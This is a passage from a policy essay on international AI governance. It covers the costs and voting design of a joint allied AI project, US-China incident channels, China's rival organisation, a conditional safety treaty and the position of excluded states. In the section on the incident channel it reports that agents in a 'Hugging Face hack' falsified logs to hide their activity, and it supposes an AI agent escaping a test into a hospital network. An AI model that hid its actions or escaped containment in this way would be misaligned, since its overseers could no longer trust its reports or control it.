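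They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht puts the cost of a comparable project at about $500 billion over four years. The estimates differ so much mainly because Leicht prices a whole programme. He allows $275–300 billion for computing, $65 billion for staff and $80 billion for measures, such as cheaper electricity, meant to keep voters and member governments from turning against it. His figure is rough, but it is closer to what finance ministers would have to pay, because a single frontier model soon falls behind.

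### Six decisions

Any joint developer, with or without the United States, would have to decide on:

- Budget: Members must order chips well before they need them, so a late vote could cost the project a whole generation. Leicht would have them commit most of their contributions in a form that a departing member could not take back.
- Staff: Top researchers expect high pay and freedom to travel, while security officials want intrusive vetting and windowless rooms. Members would also argue about how many of their own citizens got jobs.
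- Release: The project could offer a model from its own servers, license the weights to members or publish them for everyone.
- Profits: Members could divide them by investment, population or need. Intelsat paid a return on capital, and awarded contracts in proportion to investment only when a country's companies offered competitive price and quality.
- Security: Belfield cites a five-level scale on which no AI company had reached level three in 2024. Keeping out a determined foreign state takes level four or five, which would slow research and make hiring harder.
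- Stopping a run: Somebody must be able to halt training when a test goes badly, even if the project's leaders have promised results.

The last decision, whether to pause, can't wait for a summit, but pausing is expensive. If a $20 billion cluster lasts four years, each idle day wastes nearly $14 million, so a week's pause would cost about $100 million. That is little compared with the cost of a catastrophe, but enough to cause a dispute if the alarm proved false.

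### Forty votes out of a hundred

In a hypothetical example, five members have 100 votes between them: A has 40, B has 20, C and D have 15 each, and E has 10. The quota is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass.

At a quota of 60, the other four can outvote A, because 20 + 15 + 15 + 10 = 60. At 61 they fall one vote short, so A has a veto. In general, a member with w votes out of a total T can block a proposal alone if

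w > T − q

where q is the quota. As the quota rises, more members get a veto:

| Quota | Members that can block alone |
|---|---|
| 60 | None |
| 61 | A |
| 81 | A and B |
| 86 | A, B, C and D |
| 91 | All five |

The change from 60 to 61 also hurts B. At 60, A and B can pass a proposal together, but at 61, A needs any two of the other four members. B then has no more influence than E, although it has twice as many votes.

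A standard way to measure a member's voting power is to count the winning groups that would lose if that member left. At a threshold of 60, the count is 11 for A, 5 for B and 3 each for C, D and E. At 61, A still has 11 but B drops to 3, which a government paying for B's 20% of the votes would want to know before signing.

### Consensus, weighted votes and expert boards

Consensus protects each member from being bound against its will, but it also lets any member block a decision. The harm from a deadlock depends on what happens while it lasts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would create a regulator, with a council initially made up of the United States and China. The council could act only by consensus, so a deadlock would leave existing restrictions in force. But if a joint developer needed consensus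 to stop a training run, a deadlock would let the run continue.

Weighted voting is quicker and seems fair to the members who pay. The International Monetary Fund weights votes by financial contribution and requires 50%, 70% or 85% of the total vote, depending on the decision (*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, 2025). The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block anything that needs 85%. But money is a poor measure of who is at risk, because a small country that contributed 1% would suffer as much as its neighbours from an escaped model.

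An expert board can act within hours and understands what it is deciding. But voters cannot remove it, and specialists who built a model may be biased in its favor. To address accountability, the draft treaty lets the council delegate powers to a technical body whose decisions either government can veto. The body can act unless one government objects, without waiting for both to agree as consensus would require.

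Speed matters more for AI than it did for satellites. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, so a 60-day wait like Intelsat's would have taken up most of the time between the two releases. Members should use different rules for different decisions. A small expert board should be able to halt a training run at once, and no government should be able to overrule it for the first week or so. Restarting the run or releasing the model should require a large weighted majority plus most of the members, so that neither the largest contributors nor a large number of small ones can decide alone. Budgets can follow an ordinary weighted vote, since members know the date of the vote months ahead.

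### Would a joint project slow the race?

A developer that fears losing to a rival has reason to cut its safety tests short. Supporters of a joint project argue that allied developers would stop racing each other if they pooled their chips and researchers. The project might then be far enough ahead to pause for months after a bad test. *Taking control* (2023), which builds on the MAGIC proposal, also proposes a global cap on computing power so that the project would have no rivals.

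The argument works only if the project replaces other developers. A partnership of bridge powers would initially add another team trying to catch up with the American companies, which would carry on. It might eventually draw researchers away by developing AI responsibly and so push others to do the same, as Abecassis and colleagues hope. Forethought's 2026 design would replace the other developers, but it would also pay for training runs three or even ten times larger than otherwise. Progress would be faster, in return for more control over when to stop.

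Critics worry most about concentration of power. Whoever controlled the only frontier project could use it against political opponents at home or smaller states abroad. Belfield replies that rising costs had already left only four or five large companies at the frontier, and that several governments would watch each other. But a single project would concentrate power much more than four or five companies do, and in his version one government makes the decisions. Forethought's split weights and shared kill switches are a better answer, though engineers would have to show that they work.

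A joint project would also give thieves a single target. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, was a British citizen working in the American bomb programme, and the United States would remember his case when allies asked to place staff in the project. Supporters can answer that one site is easier to guard than several. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10% chance a year of having their model weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is about 27%, so a joint site would be less likely to suffer a theft even if its prominence doubled its own risk to 20%. But anyone who stole from the joint site would get the world's best model and every ally's secrets.

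Rivals might see the project as a threat and respond with sabotage or a faster programme of their own. Belfield argues that an allied project would frighten them less than a purely American one, because a president could not easily secretly persuade several governments to join a surprise attack. Members could also show rivals redacted test results. That would help if Beijing mainly feared a secret attack, but much less if it feared falling permanently behind, since the partnership would take the best chips and shut China out.

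The hardest objection to joint development is that the leader has little reason to share. Belfield says allies could help with the cost, but American technology companies are already paying for their own expansion. The American executives' requests at the Evian lunch, as reported in The Indian Express's *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*, also don't include a jointly built model. Forethought lists threats that allies could make, from withholding chip machinery to banning their citizens from American projects. It concedes that many of these seem unlikely today but expects them to become more plausible if governments believe that AI will soon transform the balance of power.

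Intelsat offers supporters of joint development some hope, because the United States could have gone ahead alone and still chose partners. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system on them would have defeated the purpose. An American government that cared as much about its standing abroad might make the same choice with AI, but the one that cut its allies off from Fable 5 in June 2026 gave no sign of such concern. A joint safety laboratory would be easier to start, since the United States could join without giving up its lead, but it would not stop the companies from racing each other.

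## Rivals and states outside the group

Whatever allied governments build together, most of the world will be outside it. That includes China, the only country besides the United States with several developers close to the frontier. Members can treat an outsider in three ways:

- Exclusion: Members withhold chips, models and findings from it, and do not discuss frontier risks with it.
- Separate channel: Members keep the outsider out of the group but talk to it about particular dangers that threaten both sides. Washington and Moscow did this in 1963, when they opened a hotline in the middle of an arms race.
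- Path to membership: Members publish conditions for joining and admit any state that meets them. An official in Brasília should be able to read the conditions and work out which laws Brazil would have to change.

A group can use these approaches at the same time. For example, it could deny China advanced chips, warn China about an escaped AI agent and offer Brazil a path to membership.

### The line between Washington and Beijing

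In 2026 the United States tightened its chip controls but also resumed official talks with China on AI safety through a separate channel. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a two-year halt before the talks resumed. Beijing confirmed in May that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

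On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not open to discussion. Within a week, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the White House wrote "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text still called the technology AI.

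Agreeing on what counts as an incident will be harder. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. They would probably also need technical staff to do this.

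The duty on companies is the weak point today. Suppose an American agent escapes from a test and enters a Chinese hospital network. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers, and their government would have to decide whether it was under attack. US officials could call to reassure them, but only if those officials knew what had happened. The Hugging Face hack, for example, fell below California's reporting threshold. VOA notes that the agents in that hack also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A developer could therefore give US officials a wrong account, which they would then pass on in good faith.

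In mid-November the channel was still not working. Officials relied largely on direct contact between senior people, according to Reuters' sources cited by VOA (2026). Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel has opened.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and described the result differently. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

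The most concrete result of the Shenzhen talks rests on a television interview, in which Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The written statements released after the talks do not include this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

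America's allies have no common warning system for AI incidents. If the US-China channel opens before they have one, the Chinese government could learn about an escaped American AI agent before the Dutch government does. Allied governments could ask the United States to send them every notice at the same time as it sends it to China.

### China's objection and its own organisation

On 16 November, the day after the San Francisco Declaration, a journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry about it. According to VOA, the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings.

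The objection is partly self-serving, since China would gain from any arrangement that gave it American chips. But Chinese suspicion extends beyond chip controls. Thorbecke cites a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. If an allied group cited a safety finding to cut off more chips, it would confirm that fear and give Chinese officials good reason to withhold their own findings. For this reason too, Thorbecke wants safety talks kept apart from the economic contest.

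China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. It is based in Shanghai and presents itself as a platform for innovation open to countries without large AI companies. It offers poorer states a seat and the prospect of practical help. By late November it had 37 members, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as also courting other countries with open-source AI, which they can use without an American company's permission.

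Nothing known about the organisation suggests that it will test frontier models or could stop a Chinese developer from releasing one. A government that joins it for training and software gets no protection from a dangerous model.

### Would a bloc draw rivals in?

Supporters of an allied bloc argue that rivals will eventually join it:

1. The allies control things that rivals want, above all advanced chips.
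2. They can agree on rules among themselves and show that the rules work.
3. A rival that wants the chips, and can see that the rules are tolerable, will prefer to join.
4. The allies will let it in.

Critics reply that the bloc will do harm:

1. A rival will see the bloc as an attempt to hold it back.
2. It will respond with a group and supplies of its own.
3. The most dangerous race is between American and Chinese developers.
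4. The bloc's rules leave Chinese developers free, so American ones will refuse to slow down.

The allies control the best chips, but China's wish to buy them seems to be weakening. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence, as it tries to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. China also has leverage as the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by The Standard. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

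The second premise of the supporters' case does not yet hold. Allied institutes have shared guidance on how to run a test, but allied governments have no common rule on when to stop a release, so rivals have nothing yet to admire or join.

China has nevertheless been adopting similar ideas without joining any allied arrangement. The Shanghai AI Lab, with the safety organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before release, and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting of serious incidents. These examples come from GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), which finds governments in both camps worried about the same four dangers: cyber attack, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. The article promotes a proposed global compact, so it may overstate the agreement, and written frameworks may not change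 what companies do. Still, it suggests that allies could influence Chinese practice more by publishing good test methods than by offering membership.

China may not be offered membership. Dario Amodei's proposed coalition rules out AI-powered repression at home, so the Chinese Communist Party would have to change how it governs to qualify.

The critics' claim about containment fits what Chinese officials and media say. Their claim about a rival group fits the dates less well, because Li proposed the Shanghai organisation five months before the United States launched Pax Silica. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Australia agreed to a dialogue with Beijing on AI safety and governance within days of signing the San Francisco Declaration. El Balad, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the Netherlands, home of ASML, issued a joint statement with China supporting international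 rules for military AI and continued talks on export controls. Trump and Xi met on 19 November despite the declaration and the new American chip rule.

Amodei has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead of China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that American anxiety depends less on benchmarks, where Chinese models have stayed behind, than on a general fear of losing that no measured lead will settle. If she is right, an allied bloc that widens the American lead will not bring about a slowdown. But Thorbecke observes that American developers seem to face the strongest pressure from each other, and an allied rule backed by Washington could ease that pressure without China's consent.

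The Nuclear Suppliers Group gives some support to both sides. The year after India's 1974 nuclear test, seven exporting countries met in London to agree on common conditions for nuclear sales. China joined in 2004, so a rival did eventually enter the group, but only after 29 years. By then Pakistan had built a bomb using designs taken from a plant in the Netherlands.

Unlike an allied bloc, the group included the Soviet Union among its seven original members. Moscow had reactors to sell and did not want more nuclear-armed neighbours, so the Western suppliers worked with it on nuclear exports while opposing it on nearly everything else. Early admission has a drawback, because the group decides by consensus and a member can keep others out, as China has done with India. For AI, the Soviet example is a reason to talk to China now about a few shared dangers rather than wait for it to accept a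 full set of rules.

### A conditional treaty

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed earlier plans and, in March 2025, recommended a conditional AI safety treaty that would include the United States and China from the beginning. They consider both countries' membership essential. Under the treaty, developers could continue their work unless tests found an unacceptable risk.

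It would work in these steps:

1. States agree to regulate models above a threshold of training compute, which their AI safety institutes set and revise.
2. The institutes or other public bodies test each such model during development, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers.
3. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and how it manages risk, while cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing they use.
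4. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, the governments make sure that development pauses.
5. Inspectors verify compliance through customs and financial data, satellite images, visits and, once the technology is ready, devices on the chips.

Ideally the treaty would also cover military models. Unlike the plan for a single world laboratory, it makes no exception for an international project.

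The condition makes the treaty easier for rivals to accept. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and have to stop work on one of their models because of a test result. Eight months later, Chinese developers reach the same ability and have to stop too. The United States loses its lead, but China does not overtake it, provided that inspectors would notice if Chinese developers carried on. Washington therefore agrees to give up its advantage only when that advantage has become dangerous, and Beijing makes the same promise.

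Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for other states to join the treaty. If the United States and China both restricted trade in AI products with states that failed to meet the standards, few governments could afford to stay out. But that pressure would not work on the two powers, which would have to want the treaty. The researchers accept that this may require people to see the risk differently, perhaps after some concrete harm, and they recommend incident reporting partly to reveal such harm.

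The proposal's weakest point is who does the testing. An institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so the United States would have to rely on a Chinese institute's findings about a Chinese model. Even the allies do not yet accept each other's tests in place of their own. The proposal also leaves open what happens when two institutes disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, which is the dispute most likely to break the treaty. Joint tests of downloadable Chinese and American models would let both sides practise testing together without revealing a secret model.

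### States without a seat

All 193 members of the United Nations can take part in its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion that has no power over developers. The first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, brought governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups to discuss AI's opportunities, unequal access to it, safety and human oversight. The United States sent a White House adviser who stressed adoption and growth. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, which will be held in New York in May 2027.

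The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is separate from the *International AI Safety Report*, though Yoshua Bengio helps lead both. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate. It presented its first report at the Geneva meeting. Like the *International AI Safety Report*, that report makes no policy recommendations. The panel argues that the problem includes countries' unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as unequal access.

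More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the July session. In them, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. An allied group that talks only about catastrophe will therefore seem remote from the concerns of many governments it wants to persuade.

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in the series that began at Bletchley. It will take place in Geneva in June 2027, a month after the UN session in New York, so states outside an allied group could agree on their requests in May and put them to the leading AI powers in June.

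Consider Nigeria, which has a large population, growing use of AI and no frontier developer. If allies write the rules without it, Nigeria loses any say over which dangers they measure, and in which languages. It may learn late that a model can break into the software its hospitals use. Its companies may also have to meet foreign standards in order to export, as they do with food and medicines. It could reasonably ask for:

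- Warnings: notice of flaws and incidents that affect its systems, whether or not it is a member.
- Tests: shared tools, and help for a regional testing institute that could work in Hausa, Yoruba and other local languages.
- Comment: a draft of each standard, with several months to propose changes and a written reply.
- Access: early use of strong models by a few vetted hospitals, banks and grid operators, for defence only.
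- A way in: published conditions for joining and a date on which members will review its application.

Warnings are the easiest benefit to grant excluded states. They require little from members and protect members too, because criminals can use hacked computers in Lagos to attack a port in Rotterdam. Access is harder to grant because each new user adds a chance of misuse or theft. Excluded states have more bargaining power than they did a year ago, because the allies have to compete with Shanghai for their support.

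### When the dangerous model comes from outside

Suppose allied governments require every frontier model to pass a test before release, and make the developer wait if the model crosses a capability threshold. A Chinese company, which the rule does not bind, then publishes the weights of a model that can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. Allied governments could forbid cloud companies to host the model, and most businesses would obey, but a criminal would run it on his own machines.

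The rule could still give defenders time. Let L be the number of months between the day allied testers find an ability in a closed model and the day an outsider publishes a model with the same ability. Let R be the months that defenders need to protect themselves. If they start at once, they are exposed for R − L months, or not at all if L is larger. With L set at eight, the results for three dangers might look like this:

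| Danger | Time needed (R) | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in hospital software | 3 months | None |
| Old encryption in a ministry | 48 months | 40 months |
| Help with making a virus | No complete protection | Indefinite |

The figures are illustrative, but they show that an allied rule works well against dangers that engineers can repair quickly and badly against biological weapons. An eight-month delay allows more vaccine research and better screening of DNA orders, but it does not produce a cure. A state that hears nothing until the model is public has no head start, so its hospitals would be exposed for the full three months.

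Bessent says attackers already use "dangerous" Chinese models, and his answer is for American laboratories to keep their lead. Stronger models help defenders who can use them, but the June cut-off showed that even close allies may not have access, and most other countries never had early access to the strongest models.

Allied institutes can test an open-weight model without asking anyone on the day it is released. For biological risk that is too late, so the developer should run the tests before release. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices for this kind of testing. They could begin with a short list of biological tests for any model whose weights a company plans to publish. Beijing has its own reason to agree, since a terrorist could use a Chinese model against China. It would be more likely to agree if the allies first imposed the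 same tests on their own open-weight developers, such as Mistral.
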